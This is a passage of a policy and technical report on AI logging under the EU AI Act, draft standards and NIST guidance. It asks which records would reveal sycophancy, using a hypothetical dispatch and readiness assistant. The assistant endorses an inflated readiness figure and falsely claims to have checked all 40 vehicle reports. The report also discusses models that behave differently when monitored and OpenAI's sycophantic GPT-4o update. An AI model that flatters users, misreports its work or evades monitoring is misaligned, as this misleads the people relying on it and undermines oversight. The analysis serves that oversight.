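As of December 2026, no provider has a duty under Article 12 to log anything. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The reasons given in its recitals are late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

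*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, notes that the postponement applies only to Chapter III of the Act. That chapter contains Articles 12, 19 and 26, but not Article 72 on post-market monitoring. Article 72 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it is hard to see which systems it could govern, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III and so are postponed too.

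Many systems will have even longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is subject to the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals add that once one unit has been lawfully marketed, later units of the same type and model are covered by the same exemption. If the provider sold its first dispatch assistant in November 2027 and didn't change the design, it could keep selling it without Article 12 logs. A supplier of language models would find it difficult to keep the design unchanged, since it would probably want to replace the model within months, and a new model could well count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could benefit a public ambulance service.

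The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the rules on logging and on providers' retention of logs, for Annex I products where sector-specific law gives equivalent protection. It must specify those cases by August 2027. Machinery is no longer under the Act's full high-risk regime, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law.

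The amendment also replaced a planned binding template for providers' post-market monitoring plans with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027. The reason given was that providers need flexibility to suit their own organisations. Many firms will presumably copy the template anyway, so if it included a check of replies against source documents, that check could become routine.

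### The two draft standards

The Act's phrase "events relevant for" is too vague for engineers to build much from, so standards bodies are writing the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft European standard on the same subject, written for the Act by the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The European draft includes parts of the international standard as its own requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) says the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one fits it to the Act.

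Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, after voting on an earlier draft closed in February. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, gives the international text a 2026 designation but still labels the European adoption a final draft. prEN 18229-1 is less advanced and went out to national members for comment on 28 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave providers about six months before the first of Article 12's new dates.

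The European standard matters more legally because, if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators will presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers. Providers may still comply in other ways, but most will want the presumption, and few will pay to log much more than the standard requires.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard, groups the triggers for a log record under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The table shows how some of these triggers apply to the supervisor's exchange.

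| Trigger | Would the 90 percent exchange set it off? |
|---|---|
| Software error | No, unless the software could tell that the figure was wrong |
| Outlier or out-of-domain input | No, the question was an ordinary one |
| Potential attack | No |
| User request, and its outcome | Yes |
| Unwanted bias | Only if the monitor looked for bias toward users' opinions |
| Model drift | Not if the assistant had behaved this way since release |
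| Human oversight | Only if someone stepped in or carried out an audit |

Because a user's request and its outcome are among the triggers, the exchange could produce a record even though nothing had visibly failed. This is an improvement on DoD's question about logging system failures. But the information the draft requires in the record is mostly about faults. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German electrical engineering association, lists what logs must capture: error codes and messages, severity, impact and system context. Logs must also record the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, the notice to the user, escalation and recovery. They must include time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

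These fields are useful for diagnosing a crash, but nearly all of them would be empty for the supervisor's exchange, because the assistant produced no error code, retried nothing and escalated nothing. An investigator would learn who had used which component and when. The final text may differ from the 2025 draft, but to shift the emphasis away from technical faults, it would have to require new fields for the content of requests and replies.

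The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. This would cover the false reply, since 90 percent is 20 points away from the truth. But software can attach an error code only to an error it detects, and it would need its own count of the working ambulances to detect this one.

Other parts of the draft allow fuller records. AI system logs "can include" user inputs and generated content, and the possible sources of information include communication between users and the system, and between the system and its components. A log that included all of this would amount to a transcript. But standards use "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements. Under one such requirement, systems must log the inputs or outputs relevant to detecting an event, and do so often enough to manage the risk. A provider whose risk assessment listed "confirms users' estimates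 without checking" would find it hard to leave out the question and the reply. But if the provider had never thought of that risk, this requirement would not oblige it to log them.

The draft also requires providers to explain and justify in their technical documentation how they chose which events to log, including any limits they set for privacy or storage reasons. If a provider left out the text of conversations, an auditor could at least read why. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, so providers have good reason to revisit their choice after release.

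### A narrow and a broad reading of Article 12(2)

The "events" in Article 12(2) can be read narrowly as technical occurrences, such as the system starting, failing, changing version, coming under attack, or having its output overridden by a person. A log line with the time, user, version and status of the supervisor's exchange would mostly satisfy this reading. On a broad reading, an event is anything relevant to risk. If an assistant's tendency to agree with dispatchers could endanger patients, the system would have to record enough for someone to detect it.

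The draft European standard provides the best support for the narrow reading. In a note on Article 12, CEN explains traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning in enough detail to verify that it matched "the version placed on the market" and stayed within its intended purpose. An assistant that has flattered its users since its release still matches that version. CEN's examples of events also fit the narrow reading, as they are changes in sensor readings, processor use, security status and data quality.

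The Act's structure also gives some support to the narrow reading. Paragraph 3 explicitly requires logs to include input data, but only for matches. A provider's lawyer might argue that it would be strange for the vaguer paragraph 2 to require every other high-risk system to store all its input without saying so. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive.

However, paragraph 3 sets a minimum for one especially intrusive technology, and that minimum does not limit what other high-risk systems must record.

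The Act also leaves EU data protection law in force, and full conversations with a dispatch assistant could contain patients' names, addresses and symptoms. A provider could reasonably argue on privacy grounds that it should not store all of that for six months in case a pattern turns up.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of verifying compliance into controls, which establish accountability and traceability, and tests, which supply empirical evidence of how a system behaves. It classes audit trails as controls and treats the two kinds of verification as complementary. This classification could be used to argue that a provider should measure a behavioural tendency such as sycophancy by testing the assistant, and that its logs need only record which version was running. However, a test before release can miss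 a fault that appears only with real supervisors and real vehicle reports.

The wording of paragraph 2 supports the broad reading. It defines the events by what they are relevant for, and a reply that could send a dispatcher looking for eight ambulances that cannot run is relevant to a health risk. Post-market monitoring also supports this reading, since a provider can hardly evaluate an assistant's performance from records that omit its answers.

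Recital 37 of the 2026 amendment lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, and Article 12 is one of those requirements. This is modest support for applying Article 12 to sycophancy, because the recital is meant to explain how the Act fits with product safety law and does not mention logging. Sycophancy may also be quite predictable once measured.

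Some of CEN's definitions are broader than its examples. An event can be a set of related occurrences, which could describe 50 replies that each drift toward the supervisor's guess. It can also be an expected change that does not occur. A log built on this definition could record that the assistant left 15 of its 40 assigned reports unopened, which would show that its claim of a full check was false. CEN also counts changes in the accuracy of a system's predictions as events, and adds that a system may present risks its provider had not identified before release.

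The broad reading fits the words of Article 12(2) better, but the narrow one will probably prevail in practice. The provider decides which events are relevant, and the draft standards give detailed guidance on faults but very little on misleading answers. Keeping full transcripts also brings storage costs and privacy duties. Researchers have proposed record formats that capture the whole interaction, but Article 12 requires none of them.

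Sycophancy shows only across many exchanges, so a provider that accepted the broad reading would have to keep the questions and replies themselves, at least for uses such as dispatch where a wrong answer could hurt someone. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and the Commission could use them to settle how far this duty extends.

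## What does NIST recommend on logging and monitoring?

NIST is a standards and research agency within the US Department of Commerce, and it does not regulate AI. Three of its publications are relevant to what an AI system's records should contain. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary advice for organisations that build or use AI. Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must draw on. NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, surveys the difficulties people have in monitoring AI systems in use. None of the three obliges agencies to look for sycophancy, because AI 800-4 mentions it but imposes no duties, and the compulsory controls in SP 800-53 are about security.

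### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The companion profile on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), adapts the framework's advice to models that produce text, images and other content. Both documents are voluntary.

The framework divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each with numbered outcomes. NIST recommends that organisations document the test sets, metrics and tools they use in testing (Measure 2.1) and monitor how a system functions and behaves in everyday use (Measure 2.4). They should also have a post-deployment monitoring plan that includes a way to capture what users report (Manage 4.1). Incidents and errors should be tracked through a documented process (Manage 4.3).

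The word "behaves" is broad enough to cover sycophancy. A logistics cell that took Measure 2.4 seriously could regularly compare the assistant's replies with the vehicle reports, but it could also display only response times and error rates and count that as monitoring. The framework describes the results an organisation should reach and leaves it to decide which records to keep.

The generative AI profile is more specific, covering twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Two of them fit the duty officer's case. Confabulation is false content that a model states with confidence, such as the claim to have checked all 40 reports. "Human-AI configuration" includes people relying too heavily on a system, as a staff would if it planned on 36 vehicles because the assistant said so. Confabulation concerns whether an answer is false, and over-reliance concerns what people do with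 it. Neither depends on whether the user's opinion influenced the answer, so neither fully captures sycophancy.

Some of the profile's suggested actions would create useful records. It suggests a retention policy that preserves the history of testing, and procedures for recording reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts. In an appendix on incidents, it also recommends version histories and records of changes. A cell that did all this would have the test results for version 3.1, the date it went live and a list of known errors. The list would miss any error that nobody reported, which is also a limitation of DoD's question about logging system failures.

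Autio and colleagues also suggest an action closer to the problem, which is to review and verify the sources and citations in a model's output, both before release and during monitoring. The assistant's reply in effect cited 40 vehicle reports, so a reviewer who checked it against them would find the error. To do this a week later, the reviewer would need the reply and the reports as they stood that morning. The profile describes the check but doesn't list the records needed for it.

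The profile also suggests that organisations consider sentiment analysis, software that estimates how people feel from their words, to gauge users' reactions to a system. This could mislead a team worried about sycophancy. An officer is likely to sound pleased when an assistant confirms their guess, so a more sycophantic assistant might well score better.

### The audit controls in SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is much closer to an instruction to keep logs. FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard, requires agencies to select controls from SP 800-53 for their information systems. National security systems have separate rules that use the same catalogue, and the controls on event logging and audit records in DoD's cybersecurity guide come from it. These controls apply to an AI assistant on a federal system, even though NIST did not write them with chatbots in mind.

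The controls on logs have the prefix AU, for "audit and accountability". AU-2 requires an organisation to decide which types of event to log and to explain why they are enough to support a later investigation. AU-6 requires staff to review the records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity. AU-9 requires the organisation to protect the records from tampering, and AU-11 requires it to keep them for a period it sets itself.

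AU-3 defines what each record must establish. It has six elements, and the invented log line for the officer's exchange already contains all of them:

| AU-3 element | In the cell's log line |
|---|---|
| Type of event | action=summarise |
| Time | Dec 03 08:14:22 |
| Place | logcell2 |
| Source | readiness-assistant |
| Outcome | status=OK |
| Identities involved | user=officer17, model=3.1 |

So a record can fully meet AU-3 without including any text from the question or the reply. "Outcome" here means whether the operation succeeded, and it did, because the assistant was asked for a summary and produced one. AU-3 does not require the record to show whether the answer was correct.

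The last element could help here because it covers objects such as files as well as people. If the cell decided under AU-2 to log each opening of a vehicle report, AU-3 would require each record to identify the report. An ordinary security control would then have preserved a list of the reports the assistant had opened, which is half of the evidence against its claim, but not the claim itself.

One control in the family, AU-14 (session audit), does cover content. DoD's guide lists it only for infrastructure. NIST includes it in none of its standard baselines (the starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems), so an agency has to decide to add it.

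Log review under AU-6 would be unlikely to flag the exchange either. A security analyst reviewing the cell's logs would be looking for unusual activity, such as logins at odd hours, repeated failures or someone reading files outside their job, rather than a routine question about readiness.

### Adapting the controls to AI

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which are selections of controls tailored to a particular kind of system. The project's home page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed uses: assistants based on large language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September instructed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's newest documents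 on ordinary AI systems therefore have "super intelligence" in their titles.

Progress has been slow. NIST planned to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but by 20 October 2026 it had listed only a concept paper and one annotated outline for the project. The outline, which NIST (2026) published in January as a discussion draft, is for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The overlay for language-model assistants, which would be the relevant one for the logistics cell, had not reached the outline stage.

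The overlays' aims also limit what they are likely to add. NIST wants them to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional goals of information security. Integrity here means that nobody has altered or destroyed information without authority. The readiness figure was 20 points too high, but the information still met this standard because the vehicle reports were intact and the officer received the reply exactly as the model wrote it.

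NIST is also working on agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to promote common standards for them, and its cybersecurity centre is running a related project on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The project's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists mostly of questions to industry, such as what metadata is essential for identifying an agent. *What NIST's AI Agent Governance Work Means for Your Board*, a guide for company directors, lists "Logging and Transparency" among the paper's five focus areas and notes that the paper is not binding.

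How an agent is identified affects whether a log can show who did the work. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post, warns that people commonly share their own passwords and accounts with agents, which leaves gaps in accountability. Suppose the readiness assistant opened files under the officer's account. The log would show that officer17 had opened 25 reports. An investigator could not tell whether the assistant or the officer had read them, and so could not say which of the two had known about the eight broken vehicles. NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

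According to the same post, passwords and access keys often appear unprotected in log files, where anyone who can read the log can copy them. A fuller transcript that included every tool call could easily contain such keys, so the cell would have to remove them or restrict access.

NIST also warns against relying too much on human approval. If an agent keeps asking for permission, people start to click "allow" without reading. The log would then contain many approvals that reflected no real judgement. An auditor who found the officer's approval beside the readiness figure should therefore hesitate to treat it as proof that anyone had checked the figure.

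*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The centre plans further posts, an online hub and formal publications, so its advice on agents is likely to become more detailed. But the project is about establishing which agent acted and with whose permission, and an agent with a perfect identity record can still be sycophantic.

### Guidance on incidents

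In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives advice on AI agents that act outside their instructions. The fifth of its ten voluntary practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

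The practices concern a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised contact with outsiders. Most incident teams would probably not count the officer's case, because they wouldn't consider a sentence in a reply about vehicle readiness a "significant" action. The case arguably fits the rest of the definition, since nobody told the assistant to claim a full review and a false claim like that makes it harder for a person to oversee the work.

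NIST's broader work on incidents is more likely to cover such cases. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 400 participants and dealt with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the workshop report, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work, along with an update of the agency's main guide to cybersecurity incidents. NIST's *AI Incident Response*, a set of workshop slides, proposes separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focusing particularly on national security and public safety. Those recommendations could reasonably cover a model that overstated military readiness by eight vehicles.

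### What practitioners told NIST

NIST discusses monitoring most fully in AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) begin by observing that tests before release cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use. They list sycophantic behaviour, false claims, hallucination and security exploits among the problems reported after deployment. They add that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and may therefore behave differently at other times.

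The survey drew on three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. The staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the material by theme into six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties. The table lists some of these difficulties.

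| Category | What it measures | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too few reliable answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Whether the service stays up and consistent | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how each influences the other |
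| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws and rules | Keeping up with changing policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Harm too thinly spread to show in single incidents |

These reports are opinions and should be weighed as such. NIST did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and the chat log, and Rao and colleagues describe them as near-verbatim. The number of people who raised a difficulty does not measure how often it occurs. The review also covered only papers released by June 2025, before most of the models now in use existed. Still, the survey establishes that people who monitor AI for a living, inside and outside government, did not think they had settled methods for it.

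The categories separate behaviours that can occur in a single reply. Sycophancy comes under human factors, where a participant asked how to monitor "dark design patterns" such as sycophancy and the tendency to treat software as human. Deception comes under security, and a false claim without any sign of deception would presumably come under functionality. Three different teams could therefore be responsible for monitoring the reply the officer received. The human factors team might study officers' satisfaction while the functionality team measured accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and neither would see that the reply erred towards the officer's guess.

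The main complaint about the logs themselves was fragmentation. In the case of the logistics assistant, the supplier's server might hold the text of the reply, the cell's file server the list of opened reports, and a login service the officer's identity. To compare the claim about 40 reports with the 25 openings, an investigator would have to join all three logs, which requires a shared identifier for the exchange and clocks that agree. Each log could meet AU-3 even if no one could connect the three. Biswas, whom Rao and colleagues cite, adds that in large systems with many agents, communication delays make it impossible to capture what all the agents are doing at one instant.

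Even where records exist, the people who need them may not be allowed to see them. Srikumar and colleagues, in another paper from the review, note that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also block sharing. Workshop participants also said that some employees use AI through personal accounts and devices, which leaves the employer with no log.

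Participants also wanted to see more of the model's workings, including its reasoning. One asked whether there is "some way to backtrack" if harm arises. An investigator can use a log to trace the version, the user and the files, but can find out why the model settled on 90 percent only if the log also records something about how the model reached that figure. Researchers in the review were still working out how best to monitor models' written reasoning.

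Missing ground truth was a separate worry. Ground truth is an independent record of the facts against which someone can check a model's statement. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, found that after deployment ground truth is "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The logistics cell does have such a record in the 40 vehicle reports. If an assistant advised officers on whether a plan was sound, they would have no comparable record to check its advice against.

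The participants' comments on user feedback are the most relevant to sycophancy. One observed that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. This bias is tolerable for most faults, since unhappy users are the ones with something to report. But sycophantic answers tend to please users, so surveys miss the cases needed to detect sycophancy. If the only complaints came from officers whom the assistant had corrected, a survey might even suggest that the assistant disagrees with users too much.

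Participants also said that too few people were thinking about the feedback loop between people and AI systems. The logistics cell could easily develop one. An officer whose guesses the assistant always confirms may grow more confident in guessing, state the next figure more firmly and check less often. Each exchange would look unremarkable on its own, so a monitor would need to follow the same officer over weeks and have the wording of each question. Most units would not want to keep such an intrusive record of their own staff. Tamkin and colleagues, who built a tool at Anthropic for finding patterns in users' conversations, describe a trade-off between privacy and level of detail, and say the tool cannot establish a user's intent for certain. Intent matters here because "confirm?" could be a request for a check or for agreement.

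Deception presents a different difficulty. Yampolskiy argues in the review that a system which knows it is being monitored could change its behaviour and so give a misleading picture. If that happened, more logs would not help, because they would record the altered behaviour. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the survey, calls methods for detecting deceptive behaviour underexplored. But misreporting may not involve a plan to deceive, and comparing the assistant's claim with the file openings would expose it either way.

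Some participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are already available. AU-3 records could encourage this habit in AI monitoring, because an agency has them for every system, in a standard form, and can quickly count requests and failures from them. Monitoring built on those counts would miss sycophancy, since a sycophantic assistant would do well on all of them.

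Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and whether it should follow a schedule or respond to incidents. Rao and colleagues list both as open questions. The case for a schedule is stronger for sycophancy, because users seldom report it. But the survey was meant to document difficulties, and it does not recommend a schedule, a sample size or a set of records.

None of NIST's guidance specifies the records that would reveal sycophancy or misreporting, although its staff have searched transcripts of agents at work and know what such records can show. The closest provision is AU-3(1), an extension of AU-3 that is part of the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. It requires audit records to contain any additional information the organisation specifies. If an agency specified "the full text of the request and the reply, and the files the model read", its compulsory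 security log would be close to a transcript. NIST advises organisations to consider limiting such additions to what their audits explicitly need, partly to protect privacy. An official who wanted to log the text of conversations would have to argue that an audit needs it, and could cite AI 800-4 as evidence that sycophancy and false claims are known problems in deployed systems.

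## What must a record contain to reveal sycophancy?

An agency that logged full requests and replies under AU-3(1) could count how often an assistant agreed with its users, but it could not tell from that count how often the assistant would have given the same answers if the users had not stated their views. Sycophancy is the difference between those two rates, so a useful record must let someone find both.

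### Sycophancy as a difference

For any answer X, such as "90 percent", the measure is:

Effect = P(model answers X, given that the user favours X) − P(model answers X, given that the user states no view)

An effect of zero means the user's view made no difference. The effect is negative if the model leans away from the user's view.

An ordinary log supplies only the first probability, because each officer asks a question once. Neutral questions from other officers are a poor substitute for the same question asked without the guess, because the two groups of questions could differ in other ways. An officer who offers a guess may know the vehicles better than one who doesn't, or may be asking on a day when the answer is obvious.

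Bhalla and Gligorić use a related measure that needs no neutral question. They push the model toward an answer in one prompt and away from it in another, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

S = log₁₀ [ (P(X, pushed toward X) + τ) / (P(X, pushed away from X) + τ) ]

Here τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the model gives the answer ten times as often when the user favours it. The highest reported score, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3, is close to 6, the maximum possible with this τ. It implies the model chose the answer about 93 percent of the time when the user pushed one way and practically never when the user pushed the other way.

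A ratio can mislead, however, because a rise from 0.2 to 2 percent and a rise from 8 to 80 percent both score about 1, although the second would affect far more decisions. A difference in percentage points is easier for staff to use, because 15 points means 15 extra endorsements in every 100 questions.

### A worked example

Suppose the logistics cell has kept full transcripts of 100 exchanges in which an officer offered a readiness figure, and the assistant endorsed the figure in 80 of them. Investigators then replay each exchange by running the same model again from the recorded context with only the officer's figure removed. In 65 of the replays, the assistant still arrives at the officer's figure.

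| | Replay gives the officer's figure | Replay gives another figure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply endorsed the figure | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Original reply did not | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

In 18 pairs the assistant gave the officer's figure only when the officer had mentioned it, and in 3 pairs only when the officer had not. The effect is (18 − 3)/100, or 15 percentage points. The standard error for paired data is √(18 + 3 − 15²/100)/100, or about 4.3 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 6 to 24 points. The assistant is very probably sycophantic to some degree, but 100 exchanges are too few to estimate precisely how much.

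Linking each replay to its original exchange makes the estimate more precise. Without this link, the investigators would have had to compare 80 out of 100 with 65 out of 100 as separate samples, and the interval would have widened to about 3 to 27 points. Each replay should therefore include the identifier of the original exchange.

The 80 endorsements alone could not show any of this, because the log would have been the same whatever the replays produced. If the replays had also produced the officers' figures 80 times, the effect would have been zero, and the officers would have been good at guessing. With 20 matches instead, the effect would have been 60 points.

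The effect also doesn't show who was right. To find out, the investigators need the vehicle reports as they stood at the time. If most of the 18 officers whose figures swayed the assistant guessed too high, the cell has been planning on vehicles it does not have.

### Allowing for chance

A model's output varies from run to run, so some of the 21 pairs that changed may have changed by chance, and nobody can identify 15 particular replies as the sycophantic ones.

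A second set of replays, with the officer's figure left in, serves as a check. If the assistant endorsed the figure in 79 of these, the replays would closely match the original conditions. If it endorsed the figure in only 70, then 10 of the 15 points would have come from something else that differed in the replays, such as a setting or a missing document.

Repetition helps with single incidents too. The investigators could replay the 08:14 exchange ten times with the guess of 90 percent and ten times without it. If the assistant answered 90 percent nine times with the guess and once without it, they would have good evidence that the guess had produced the reply. Buchan (2026) similarly ran ten trials of each item and stance in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*.

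### When the user's opinion is evidence

An officer who suggests 90 percent may have just walked round the vehicle park, so part of the 15 points could be reasonable. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by adding a third condition. The model gives a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named third person's opinion, and then with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The extra movement from the second condition to the third shows how much more weight the model gives the opinion when it is the user's.

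The split differed greatly between models. GPT-4o mini made about four-fifths of its total shift when the opinion came from a third person. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, hardly shifted until the opinion came from the user. Atwell and colleagues also found that deference can make an answer more accurate, which they describe as being right for the wrong reason. A model that gives new evidence too little weight may end up closer to the right probability by moving toward the user's opinion.

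Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much apparent deference to users is a general readiness to accept claims in the prompt. They gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim least often when it came from a neutral third party, more often when it came from the user, and far more often when it came from a source that seemed credible, such as an expert. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

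They also tested whether the models' answers depended on who would see them. In some prompts, they told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models agree to win immediate approval, though training on users' approval could still have created the habit of agreeing.

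The officer's staff would be misled either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. The investigators can look for the cause by running one more set of replays, replacing the officer's own guess with "the maintenance sergeant thinks we are at 90 percent". If the assistant endorses the sergeant's figure as often as it endorsed the officer's, it is accepting unsupported figures from anyone.

A low score can also mean that a model resists corrections it should accept. In tests that included corrections the models needed, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Investigators should therefore include some replays in which the officer offers a good reason, such as five vehicles returning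 from repair that morning, and check that the assistant changes its answer.

Shapira and colleagues judge whether a change was warranted by the support the model had at the time, because an unsupported guess can turn out to be true. By that standard, the record must preserve the information that was available to the assistant. For the officer's question, that means the text of the 25 opened reports.

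### What usage metrics missed in GPT-4o

Replays are expensive, but ordinary usage data may not expose a flattering model without them. In April 2025 OpenAI had a great deal of such data, with about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and it still released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

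Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

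The metrics measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like agreement. This preference probably also contributed to the fault, because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional training signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

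A small set of paired prompts might have revealed the change before release. OpenAI could have asked the old and new versions the same questions, with and without a user's opinion, and compared how much the opinion changed each version's answers. It has since said that it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the behaviour was wrong, and on Monday it began a full rollback. User feedback helped here because the change was dramatic and enough people complained. An assistant that nudges readiness figures upward a few times a week would be unlikely to draw as many complaints.

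OpenAI has since built other ways of searching its conversations. One, described on its alignment blog, uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened. OpenAI reports that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This is a sensible way to find many faults, but for sycophancy it has the same weakness as the sentiment analysis that NIST suggests.

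### What a replay needs

A replay is informative only if it recreates what was available to the model. The table lists the records needed to replay the officer's exchange and what each would contribute.

| Record | Use in the replay |
|---|---|
| User's exact message | Shows the guess, how firmly the officer put it and what to remove |
| System prompt | Restores the standing instructions, such as "be concise and supportive" |
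| Earlier turns | Show whether the officer had already mentioned 90 percent |
| User profile or memory | Restores what the assistant had stored about this officer |
| Retrieved documents | Restore the vehicle reports as they stood that morning |
| Tool results | Restore what came back from each request, including errors |
| Exact model snapshot | Ensures that the same model answers |
| Sampling settings | Restore the degree of randomness and any limit on length |

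Small omissions from a record can matter. When Atwell and colleagues changed "I believe" to "I think" and then to "I'm pretty sure" for one small model, the total shift was more than twice as large with "I'm pretty sure" as with "I think". A summary such as "user suggested 90 percent" would lose that distinction. The system prompt can also have surprising effects. When Bhalla and Gligorić added an instruction not to be sycophantic, sycophancy decreased in some models and increased in others.

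The GPT-4o episode shows why a record needs more than the model's name. OpenAI had released five major updates under that name in about a year. On the Sunday night before the rollback, it also changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, so the same update behaved differently on Monday morning. If a log recorded only "GPT-4o", nobody could tell from it which version or system prompt was in use. OpenAI also found that stored memories about a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

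### Removing the user's view

If the investigators delete the officer's guess from "I think we are at 90 percent, confirm?", the remaining message reads oddly. They could substitute "What is our readiness?", but that also removes the request to confirm. "Confirm our readiness figure" keeps the request but might imply that a figure already exists. Neither version is perfectly neutral, so the investigators should try several and report the results for each.

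*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises sycophancy benchmarks for holding constant details that may affect the score, such as the number of turns and the wording of the pushback. Benchmarks also differ in what they count as sycophancy. Depending on the dataset, *SyPS* (2026) counts agreeing with a loaded statement, validating the user's framing of an open question, or taking the user's side in a moral dispute. A sycophancy score in a traceability matrix therefore needs the test prompts and scoring rule beside it.

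Sometimes it isn't clear whether the user expressed a view. In the pilot by Li and colleagues, three annotators often disagreed about this. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.67 on the final verdict but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue. Readers may disagree about whether a leading question or an anxious tone counts as a cue.

Long conversations are harder still. If the officer mentioned 90 percent in the first message and the assistant accepted it, every later turn may depend on that figure. Deleting the first mention would leave the assistant's own references to 90 percent in place. The investigators would have to rerun the conversation from the first message, with a person or a program playing the officer.

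### Agents and retired models

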